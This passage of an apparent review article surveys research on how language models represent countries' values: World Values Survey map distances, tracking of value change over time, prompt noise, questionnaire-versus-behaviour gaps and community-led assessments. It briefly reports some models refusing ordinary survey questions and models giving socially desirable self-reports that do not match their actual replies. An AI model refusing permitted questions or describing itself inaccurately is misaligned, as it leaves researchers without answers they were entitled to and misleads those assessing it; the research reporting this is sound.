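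Evidence from other countries is thinner but similar. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared models from the United States, Poland and China with WVS respondents in three countries, and none of the models matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of the three. This may be partly because it has only about a third as many parameters as the other two. Small size can't explain why China was among the six countries that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 matched worst in the study by Liu and colleagues.

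Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for the first stage of training. Most of the Indian models they tested were built from a global model that had already completed that stage, so the study is a better test of adapting a global model than of training one from scratch on local text. Adaptation can also move error from one group to another. In the study of the American, Polish and Chinese models, the Polish model received extra training on the five groups it matched worst. Its error fell by 16.8%, but its worst-matched groups changed from Americans to older Chinese people.

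### Where recent models place countries

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, by Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp (September 2026), is the study that best separates what a model expresses by default from the information it has about a country. It tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times between 1999 and 2023. The models generated response distributions for the ten map indicators under three prompts. The first named neither country nor year, the second named the country, and the third named the country and the year of a survey.

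The table gives each model's average distance from the countries' most recent positions. For scale, countries are on average 0.40 units from the center of this map. The last column, explained below, shows how far each model's picture of a country lags behind the latest survey.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Years behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
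| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 |

Naming the country removed between 61% and 71% of the error. In the study by Tao and colleagues, naming the country removed only 35% of the error for GPT-4o. Newer models may well know more about individual countries, but the two studies also used different countries and ways of asking, so the models alone can't explain the whole difference.

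Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia (Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). A shortage of online text does not easily explain this, because Japanese and Korean text is plentiful online. Taiwan had also been one of GPT-4o's worst results.

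The models made some errors in a consistent direction. All except Gemini placed countries too far toward self-expression values, and all except Qwen placed them slightly too far toward traditional values. Claude also placed countries too close together, with a spread on the traditional-to-secular axis only 65% as wide as in the survey.

To test how up to date the models' answers were, the researchers took the answers to prompts that named a country but no year and checked which survey wave they matched best. They excluded four countries whose values had hardly changed. Averaged over the remaining countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest wave. But when countries were checked individually, the latest wave was the best match for only 36% of them with Claude, 42% with GPT-5.5 and about 57% with the other two models. The lag in the table is the number of years between the best-matching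 wave and the latest one, averaged over countries.

The lag probably overstates how out of date the models are. A model's answers can match an old wave but not a future one, so any imprecision counts as being behind. Most of these countries have three or four waves. A model matched to one of them at random would match the latest about 30% of the time and be about 1.2 waves behind on average. Claude was 0.97 waves behind, which is not clearly different from chance, while Gemini (0.67) and Qwen (0.69) did better. Claude's seven-year lag may therefore come from imprecise answers as much as from outdated ones. Any real lag would add to the age of the surveys themselves.

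Liu and colleagues had found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched wave 7 better than waves 5 and 6, which agrees with the averages in the newer study. But they tested only countries where a model's score was within 0.02 of the average human distribution's score, so the result doesn't apply to countries that the models match badly, such as Egypt or Myanmar.

### Whether models follow changes in values

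A model can place Japan correctly today without having learned how the country's values changed. To test whether models capture such changes, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* compared each country's movement across the map with the movement in a model's answers for the same survey years. The general direction was usually right, with the angle between the two movements under 90° for 83% to 92% of countries, depending on the model, and under 45° for 50% to 69%.

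The models underestimated movement in ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey. In the median case, they reproduced only 45% to 68% of the distance. They overestimated movement in the four most stable countries, which had moved a median of 0.097 units, but between 0.113 and 0.170 units in the models' answers.

Getting the direction right is also easier than it sounds, because nearly every country in the sample moved toward secular-rational and self-expression values, and a model could score well by moving all of them that way. A shuffling test checks whether the models had any information about when each country changed. It divides a model's path into steps between surveys and compares each step with the country's real step over the same years. The score for a step is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction,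 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The test then shuffles the model's steps across periods and scores them again. The timing signal is the average score in the correct order minus the average score after shuffling.

Suppose a country became more secular between 2005 and 2012 and more self-expressive between 2012 and 2018, by equal amounts. A model that reproduces both steps scores 1 when its steps are compared in the correct order and 0 when they are swapped. A model that moves the country diagonally in both periods gets the overall direction exactly right, but it scores 0.71 in either order and so gets no credit for timing.

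Another test covered countries that had changed direction. The researchers divided the straight-line distance between a country's first and last positions by the length of its path. This ratio is near 1 for a straight path and near 0 if the country ended close to where it began. They repeatedly resampled the survey respondents to make sure that a low ratio was not due to chance. They also required a turn of roughly 120° or more and a similar bend on Welzel's two newer value indices. Six countries met these criteria: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. A model counted as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120° at the same survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn.

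| Model | Share of real movement, ten steadily changing countries | Timing signal | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 0.123 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 0.085 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0.049 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68% | 0.003 | 0 |

Only Gemini's and Claude's timing signals were statistically distinguishable from zero, and Claude's barely was. Most countries have two steps, so the only possible shuffle is a swap. Among the 14 countries with three steps, the signals were stronger, and GPT-5.5's was also distinguishable from zero. When the researchers dropped the nine countries with missing indicators, only Gemini's was. Qwen moved countries the furthest but showed no sign of timing in any version of the test, which suggests that it was applying a general trend.

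The models turned sharply at the right survey in seven of the 24 combinations of model and country, but only four of those turns covered enough distance. Claude, for example, turned by 150° at Zimbabwe's 2012 reversal but covered only 19% of the distance. Six countries are too few to rank the models. A change in how one survey round was carried out could also look like a reversal, and resampling the respondents would not reveal it.

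Adding the year of the latest survey to a prompt that named the country made almost no difference. Each model's average distance from that survey's position changed by less than 0.01.

A map position combines answers to several questions, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing questions one at a time. The benchmark, published in October, contains 10,360 pairs of surveys in which people in one country answered the same question in two different years. They cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022 and come from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018.

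Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, estimated the response distribution for each year. To separate errors about a country from errors about how opinion there had changed, the researchers kept only the 75% of questions and countries on which each model did best without a year in the prompt. Even in this subset, when opinion had shifted between two years, both of a model's estimates were closer to the real answers from the same year in 80% to 87% of pairs. Each estimate was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9% to 15%.

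As in the September study, the models captured the direction of change better than its size. When the real shift was larger, they got its direction right more often but reproduced a smaller share of it. The share falls partly because it is calculated by dividing by the size of the real shift, but that doesn't explain why some models gave identical estimates for both years even when opinion had changed a great deal. The models were weakest on politics. Where opinion had shifted strongly, they got the direction right in only about half the cases for democracy and social inequality, compared with 82% to 94% for family and life priorities.

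Saha and colleagues also found that naming a year gave little or no improvement on average, though it helped all six models when the year was an older one, before a very large shift in survey answers. Without a year, the models' answers fitted the newest survey best in only 46% to 48% of cases. That is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because chance alone would give 50% when a question has only two survey years to choose from.

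The two studies used different questions and scores and mostly different models, so their shared finding on the size of change is fairly secure. However, both relied on stated distributions, and a model might do better if it could look up old surveys or reason about a country's history before answering.

### Default values and knowledge of a society

A model can describe a society well even when its default answers are far from that society's, and the reverse can also happen. GPT-4o described Jordanians well when told to answer as one, but its default answers were further from Jordan's than from any other country's. Its default answers were close to Finland's, but it described Finns poorly when told to answer as one.

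*The Culture Within* found a similar split inside the three models it tested. Their default answers fitted five English-speaking countries best, but their internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt) still distinguished among many other societies. Distances between 43 countries in those representations correlated with distances in the WVS at 0.28, 0.34 and 0.52. Geographic distance had a correlation of only 0.25 with the survey distances, and the models' distances still correlated with the survey's when the comparison was limited to pairs of countries that were equally far apart and in the same part of the world. A lack of information about other societies therefore can't fully explain why the default answers lean towards English-speaking countries.

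A developer can cite the distances of 0.15 to 0.24 in the September study as evidence that recent models can describe many countries' average values fairly well when asked, but these distances are weak evidence about the advice that users in those countries get. The European results are closer to how users ask for advice, since the prompts named no country, and the newest models still matched Swedes better than Bulgarians. The distances of 0.49 to 0.62 don't quite measure default values, since even the prompt that produced them asked for an estimate of a population's answers.

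## How reliable and valid the survey scores are

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. If the reading changes every time the same person steps on the scale, the scale is unreliable, and there is little point in asking whether it is valid.

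*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tests reliability in language models by rewording questions and reversing the answer options, which should not change the answers. It tests validity by checking whether a model's scores on different tests are related as theory predicts, and whether they match the model's behavior in practical tasks. Such checks are rare in research on models' values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring a model's values or cultural orientation and found reliability statistics for only three.

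### Noise in a model's answers

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, published in August 2026, An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad asked twelve models, in English, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Nine were small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To measure random variation, they asked each question ten times with the same prompt but a different seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. To measure the effect of the prompt, they asked each question after 30 different introductions, ten in each of three tones. The neutral introductions told the model that it was, for example, "an average human being" responding to a survey question. The friendly ones invited it to share its honest thoughts, and the combative ones told it to be direct and decisive. They then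 calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

The ratio divides the standard deviation of one model's answers by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

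The survey measures the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B's answers to this question had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across prompts, while the standard deviation of the models' averages was 1.90. The ratio is (2.26 + 3.74)/1.90, or 3.16. This figure is itself uncertain because Mistral gave a usable answer to only 18 of the 30 prompts.

Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had too few answers to calculate a ratio. Among the other 117 combinations, 49 had a ratio above 1, including 14 with a ratio above 2. Abortion was the least reliable question, and the index of qualities that children should learn was the most reliable. The larger commercial models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini's on only two, although both models received the same prompts in the same period.

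Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 2.39 units apart, so a change of tone could move one model about as far as the distance between two companies' products. Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. (These distances aren't comparable with those that Tao and colleagues reported, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from countries' average answers instead of individuals' answers.)

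Two models had no position because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride.

The models' lean toward self-expression values did hold up. With neutral prompts, all ten models that could be placed on the map, including four Chinese ones, fell on the self-expression side, with scores from 0.88 to 6.05. The other two prompt tones moved models further in that direction on average. On the traditional-to-secular axis, the same models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, so the study doesn't support a general claim that they are secular.

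### Weaknesses of the noise-to-signal ratio

The spread between models is an odd measure of the cultural signal. Suppose a model's answers about homosexuality vary by a total of 0.6 points across seeds and prompts. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio of the variation to that standard deviation is 0.3, and the answers pass as reliable. If the models nearly agree and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio for the same answers is 2. The higher ratio would show that the question doesn't distinguish the models, but not that researchers have misjudged how far the models' answers are from those of people in Jordan.

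Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding any question with a ratio above 1 from cultural conclusions. If every model gave nearly the same liberal answer, this rule could exclude the best evidence of a shared lean. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is closer to Jordan or to Finland should compare the noise with the differences between countries instead. The ratio also depends on which models are included, since adding a model with unusual answers widens the spread and lowers the ratios of the others.

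Adding the two kinds of noise together is deliberately cautious. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For Mistral on the importance of God, this gives 4.37 instead of 6.00 and lowers the ratio to 2.30. The ratio also describes a single answer to a single prompt. Averaging over ten wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, removes much of the random variation, though not a shift that affects all ten. However, the researchers ran Claude at settings that gave the same answer every time, so its seed noise is zero and its ratios are minimums.

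A model can have a low ratio and still change its answer from prompt to prompt. Claude's ratio for homosexuality was 0.57, yet with 25 of the 29 other prompts it chose a different number than with the first. Those changes were mostly small compared with the differences between models.

Despite their paper's title, Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check on reliability only. The distinction matters because a model can give the same strange answer every time. Qwen2.5-3B was the steadiest of the twelve models, with no noise at all on seven questions, but its answers put it so far toward the secular-rational end that its position was above the top edge of the printed map.

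### Stability, extrapolation and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already compared noise with the differences between countries. They tested five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and examined three assumptions behind many earlier studies.

One assumption is that a model's cultural alignment is stable, meaning it doesn't depend on details of the test. The researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. The comparison probably understates the problem, because the formula they print halves the real difference when the two sets contain the same number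 of answers.

The researchers also tested stability on a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 such pairs. Requiring an explanation before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the models' preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.02 on their preference about power distance (how readily people accept unequal power). This test is less convincing as evidence of randomness because some of the changes weren't trivial. A hiring manager and a career coach, two of the roles they assigned, could reasonably judge the same letter differently.

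Another assumption is that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then by fewer of them, and checked whether the same countries were still grouped together. With only a few dimensions, the agreement was close to chance for both the survey data on people and the models' answers, so the problem applies to cultural dimensions in general. A model that matches Germans on individualism may be far from them on everything else. The model results are harder to interpret because each model answered for only 13 of the countries, which mixes differences between models with differences between countries.

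To test steerability, the researchers told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. Using a prompt that software had optimized with real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, the answers of another country chosen at random would be a better guide to a country's answers than the model's.

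The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, however, because a single answer can't match a divided population, while two divided countries can easily have the same average. Real people would also seem unrepresentative of their own countries on this test. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 shows how much the result depends on the prompt.

Khan and colleagues' last experiment tested other researchers' claim, based on questions that forced the model to choose, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues offered a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o's answers did rank the countries. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This shows that a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference, though the neutral option may also let a model avoid a question on which its behavior would be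 uneven. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that all such tests are invalid, and they accept that the three assumptions may hold in narrower circumstances.

### Evidence that some results are stable

The models in that study gave one answer at a time. Liu and colleagues had models state a whole response distribution and found much less variation. They shuffled the answer options, reduced the examples in the prompt from five to three, or changed the percentages in the examples. After each change, they correlated a model's new scores for the countries with its original ones. All 24 correlations, three for each of the eight models, were between 0.966 and 0.998.

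This supports using stated distributions, but less strongly than the figures suggest. Liu and colleagues changed the format and the examples, but not the question wording or the tone. A correlation also misses any shift that affects all countries equally. Countries whose people answer much like the world average tend to score well with every model, which would keep the order of countries similar even if a model's answers changed. Measuring how far each stated distribution moved would be a stricter test.

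Didenko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models with one another. They gave twenty models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian ones, 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. The scenarios varied in topic and in the model's role, such as advising someone or judging another person's behavior. Eleven of the models were also tested in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' rankings agreed across conditions more than chance would explain. A claim that one model chose more secular options than another is therefore safer than a claim based on any single score.

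A stable ranking can still reflect the order of the answer options rather than the models' values. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it, and they never reversed the order in the main test. A model that tends to choose the second option would rank high every time, whatever values it expressed elsewhere. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its records don't include the sample size or the models used.

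Such habits may be common. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, many of which include both a statement and its opposite. People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, so their two sets of scores correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. The models' scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. The Inglehart–Welzel map is partly protected against this because a model that habitually chose high numbers would look religious on the importance of God but secular on abortion.

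### Questionnaire answers and ordinary conversation

A reliable score can help predict a model's advice only if the model's questionnaire answers resemble what it writes to users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, using eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They gave the models long and short versions of a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and power. Respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar each one is to them.

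To measure the values that models express in ordinary use, Song and colleagues took 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, an internet forum and an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and these ratings linked the replies to particular values. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, then ranked the ten values by the likelihood of the replies that expressed them.

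The two versions of the questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies averaged only about 0.3 and varied widely between models. With the long questionnaire, it was 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for a Qwen 3 model. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the weak match in models wasn't simply due to the tests being unrelated.

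Song and colleagues think that models recognize what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the items to make the underlying value less obvious, models answered related items less consistently. When they told models to answer as people of different demographic groups, the questionnaire answers changed in ways that matched real differences between the groups, but the likelihood of the replies didn't change in the same ways. If country prompting works the same way, a model that gives accurate survey answers as a Jordanian might still give a Jordanian user much the same advice as it gives anyone else.

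The models in this experiment didn't write the replies themselves. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten written by a model, the most likely prepared one typically ranked fourth out of fifteen, so the prepared replies were plausible but not quite typical.

Studies with other methods have also found a gap between models' questionnaire answers and their other responses. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into practical scenarios and found that models' agreement with a statement poorly predicted what they did in the matching scenarios. *STONIC* (2026) compared ratings, choices and free text across 35 model setups and kept the results separate instead of combining them into one profile. Didenko and colleagues found that the typical correlation within a model between its values questionnaire and its free text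 was 0.04.

Questionnaires written for people may ask models about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this by building a questionnaire around traits on which models differ. The study compared the models' answers with ratings of 2,500 samples of their writing, made by 151 people and three model judges. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their writing only for verbosity. For responsiveness, the questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, even though the people and the judges agreed fairly well (0.59). A researcher who used only model judges would have thought the questionnaire much more valid than people's ratings suggest.

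*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that answers to values questionnaires corresponded only weakly to choices in scenarios, for people as well as models. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' human results, which showed that the relationship was unlikely to be due to chance but did not show that it was strong. It seems fairer to ask whether a questionnaire predicts a model's behavior as well as it predicts a person's than to expect a perfect match. The answer may also depend on the questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared broad personality questions with questions about a specific behavior, asking them either in the same conversation as the behavioral task or in a separate one. It describes the match between answers and behavior as selective.

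Most of these studies measured personality or Schwartz's values, so their results may not fully apply to the WVS. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) came closer to the WVS by turning the themes of the cultural map into practical choices. For example, the question on the importance of religion became a decision about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Three small models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values when asked directly, and leaned further that way in the scenarios.

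To check whether the scenarios measured the same values as the survey, the researchers gave both to 65 Vietnamese people. The answers were significantly related for six of the ten themes. For the other four, the scenarios may have measured different values, or the relationship may have been too weak to detect with so few respondents. In the holiday example, a mismatch could arise because a devout member of a religious minority might welcome elective holidays.

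Models' advice also leans individualist. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts indicated ten countries through language, a sentence such as "I am from India", or both. Two other models rated the 840 replies for individualism on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 0.76 points more individualist than WVS answers to related questions. The gap was 1.85 for a woman's career after marriage, but −0.26 for challenging a manager, where the models advised more deference than the survey answers implied.

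The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because a rating of a model's advice and a national average on a survey question aren't on the same scale, even if both run from 1 to 5. The same problem affects the negative gap for Japan (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata takes as evidence that the models stereotype Japanese people as group-oriented. That gap could also arise if the models gave everyone similar advice and Japan's survey answers were unusually individualist. The two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575, and no humans rated the replies. The difference between marriage and work is still informative, because placing a model at a single point on a cultural map would hide it.

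The broad lean that surveys find is more credible because it also appears in some tests of practical advice. There is much less evidence that a model's exact survey score predicts what it will tell a particular user.

### Checks for a published score

A researcher who publishes a model's distance from a country should include enough information for readers to judge how much the result depends on the method. At a minimum, this means publishing:

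- the result with the survey's original wording, with the options in both orders and with at least two tones of prompt
- a margin of error, and a comparison of the noise with the differences between the countries in question
- the result for each question, with refusals counted separately
- the score on a second measure of distance
- the prompts and the rules for excluding questions, fixed before the test began

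The original wording matters because a paraphrase can hide a problem, such as a model's refusal to answer. AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to say how important God was, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. That version had the worst median noise-to-signal ratio of the ten questions, 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95, but some of the refusals returned. Paraphrases are still useful for measuring how much wording matters, as in Johnson's benchmark, as long as researchers also report the result for the original question.

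A second measure is worth the small extra effort. In Libovický's tests, the mean squared difference and KL divergence correlated at only 0.47 overall. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral but 0.28 for Llama 3, so a study of Llama 3 could reach a different conclusion just by changing the measure. Khan and colleagues recommend registering study plans in advance, as many psychologists do, so that researchers can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

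Asking the same question many more times is usually a poor use of a limited budget. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient from 0.347 to only 0.365. Changing the order of the options or adding questions would probably reveal more. Repeats can also make a result look more certain than it is. In their own test, 225 scenarios (one was a duplicate) with 30 runs each gave 6,750 answers per model, but the runs were nearly identical. Treating them as independent would have made the margin of error about 5.5 times too small. The margin should reflect the number of different questions. (Repeating a test months later answers another question, which is whether the model itself has changed.)

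None of these checks shows whether the score predicts the advice a model gives. To test that, a researcher needs to collect the model's replies to ordinary requests on the same subjects and have people from the reference population rate at least some of them.

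## Assessment by members of a community

Community members who read what a model writes can catch mistakes that no survey item covers. For *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had people from five African communities read AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. One story presented umxhentso, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food. "This is not an error a human storyteller would make," an AmaXhosa reader said.

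In most assessments of this kind, researchers define the community, recruit and pay a cohort of members, decide what to test, collect judgments and the reasons for them, deal with disagreements and report the results. The studies differ most in which of these steps they let members decide.

### Who counts as a member

Nationality alone is a poor test of membership, since a citizen may have grown up abroad and a lifelong resident may hold a foreign passport. Yao and colleagues also asked about ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and the culture people identified with for Re³Culture, their dataset on four Asian countries. They accepted only people whose answers consistently indicated a long connection with the community.

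They then recruited more than 150 people per country, of different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. On a values questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the countries did (0.354). A cohort from a single age group or region could therefore misrepresent its country almost as badly as a cohort from a neighboring country would.

Small cohorts can't represent every part of a community. Ochieng and colleagues recruited 19 "culture representatives", about four from each of five communities: Hausa in northern Nigeria, AmaXhosa in South Africa, Luo and Kikuyu in Kenya, and Xichangana in Mozambique. All of them identified with the community, had lived in its region and used its language. But they were all aged 18 to 44, so nobody older judged stories about type 2 diabetes, which is more common in later life.

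Some researchers turn to organizations that already work with people who are hard to reach. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a project that tested how well models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first interviewed representatives of five Indian civil-society organizations working in health care. This approach risks having professionals speak for the poor, and the representatives stressed that their views were no substitute for those of users.

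The project therefore also hired 15 native speakers to write the questions. They were between 19 and 36, all of them used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They are probably more like India's current chatbot users than like the low-income and rural patients whom the organizations know.

### Pay and workload

Judging culture carefully takes a lot of time. Each representative in the African study attended a one-hour training session, practiced on 20 stories over a week and discussed the practice for another hour. For the study itself, they assessed 40 more stories and took part in three group discussions of about two hours each. They received an internet allowance and gift vouchers in return. The researchers recruited them through collaborators and community contacts. Recruiting this way makes it easier to get people to commit to so much work, but it favors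 those who are well connected and have time to spare.

For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held eight discussion groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people from four American communities: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants filled in a half-hour questionnaire and joined a 90-minute video discussion, for which they received $150.

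Samiksha paid by the piece, at 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each question and 20 for each judgment. Piece rates reward speed, which is a problem when researchers want a considered reason with every answer. The five organizations received no payment. Hamna and colleagues had hoped the organizations would write sample questions and ideal answers, but they could spare only a few hours. The researchers plan to pay organizations in later rounds, which seems fair because the first round depended on their knowledge.

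### Deciding what to test

Researchers who write questions without local help may ask about customs the community doesn't have. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier test for asking about the main Thanksgiving dish in northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

The choice of material can also shape the findings, though less noticeably. For STELA, outside experts listed themes in hostile speech about each community. The researchers had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on those themes and picked examples that were neither harmless nor plainly offensive. In one, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work meant they were "no longer considered underprivileged" and couldn't get a scholarship. Members discussed whether such replies were appropriate, and the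 researchers turned their comments into 38 rules for chatbots.

About a fifth of the STELA rules concerned impartiality. By the researchers' count, none of the published rules for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 did. Bergman and colleagues see this as a difference between the priorities of communities and those of developers. That may be right, but the community members had just read conversations chosen for possible bias against them, so they were bound to raise impartiality. They had little opportunity to raise long-term risks from AI, which only the Claude rules mentioned. However, the researchers asked each community's first group what was missing and used the answers to choose examples for the second group.

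Samiksha gave community members more say. The organizations suggested topics, and the native speakers wrote 810 questions on them. One asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever. Another asked what to do when older women at home want a baby breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A textbook-based test would be unlikely to include that disagreement, which is the part of the question that tests whether a model understands the family.

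The researchers' examples still influenced what the writers asked. A sample question about snakebites led to several about rat bites. The writers also tended to ask for general information and seldom described an emergency. Real chatbot logs contain more urgent questions, and the researchers translated 260 of them, but many made little sense outside the original conversation and none were used in the test.

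Yao and colleagues let participants pick situations from a prepared list. Participants answered only the questions they had rated highly for importance in their culture, difference from other cultures and realism. Family, education and work were popular topics in all four countries, but Singaporeans chose religion and politics more often than participants elsewhere did.

The weakness of this method is that language models screened the candidate questions before any participant saw them. The models kept a question only if they gave different answers for different cultures, so the screening could remove questions about real cultural differences that the models' answers did not reflect. This is a serious gap in material meant for testing or improving models, because those are the differences they most need to learn.

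### Personal values and community expectations

A member can judge a model's response by her own standards or by her community's. Suppose a woman would happily move her father into a nursing home but knows that her neighbors would find it shameful. If a researcher asks her whether a model's advice to choose a nursing home is acceptable, her answer depends on whose standards she thinks the question is about.

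Yao and colleagues asked participants both what they personally thought was right and what they believed their community broadly expected, and told them not to mix the two. The resulting value profiles were similar but not identical. Since the same people gave both sets of answers, the difference can't be due to who took part.

People's answers about their own values are better evidence of what they value now than their beliefs about what their community expects. Those beliefs can lag behind changes in opinion, exaggerate the most visible norms and repeat stereotypes. But private opinions alone don't determine a social norm. If most people in a town accept nursing homes but each believes that the others disapprove, a family that uses one may still face gossip, and good advice would mention that risk.

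Researchers should say whether they want raters' personal opinions or their judgments of what the community expects, and many don't. Bergman and colleagues asked whether a chatbot's reply was appropriate, which tends to elicit a personal opinion. Ochieng and colleagues asked how connected a story felt to the community, which is closer to a question about shared expectations. The two kinds of rating would not be comparable even if they came from the same people.

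### Collecting judgments and reasons

The simplest judgment is a choice between two replies, but it reveals little about values. Yao and colleagues examined conversations about values or controversial subjects in PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people chose between chatbot replies and explained their choices. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Without the explanations, a researcher could easily have read a preference for the more helpful reply as a cultural preference.

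In a study published in August 2026, Ochieng and colleagues collected reasons in unusual detail. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and several small open ones, wrote 199 stories about everyday life with diabetes, each with four short illustrated paragraphs. Representatives judged how connected every paragraph and picture felt to their community, marked the words or parts of the image that influenced them, and labeled each marked detail as fitting or not. They then scored the whole story from 0 to 100.

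They marked 18,805 details. Of the details in the text, 86% fitted the community, compared with 74% of those in the pictures. One image model produced all the pictures, mostly by editing the previous picture, so the difference is not evidence that image models in general do worse than text models.

From the group discussions that followed, the researchers identified eight ways in which stories went wrong.

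| What went wrong | Example or description |
| --- | --- |
| Substitution | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, turned up in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
| Norm violation | A man wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which a Xichangana reader called disrespectful |
| Omission | An AmaXhosa reader called one story "a story anybody from any culture could narrate" |
| Forced insertion | A Kikuyu name appeared in a story whose other details came from elsewhere |
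| Wrong register | Stories for Mozambique used verb forms typical of Brazilian Portuguese |
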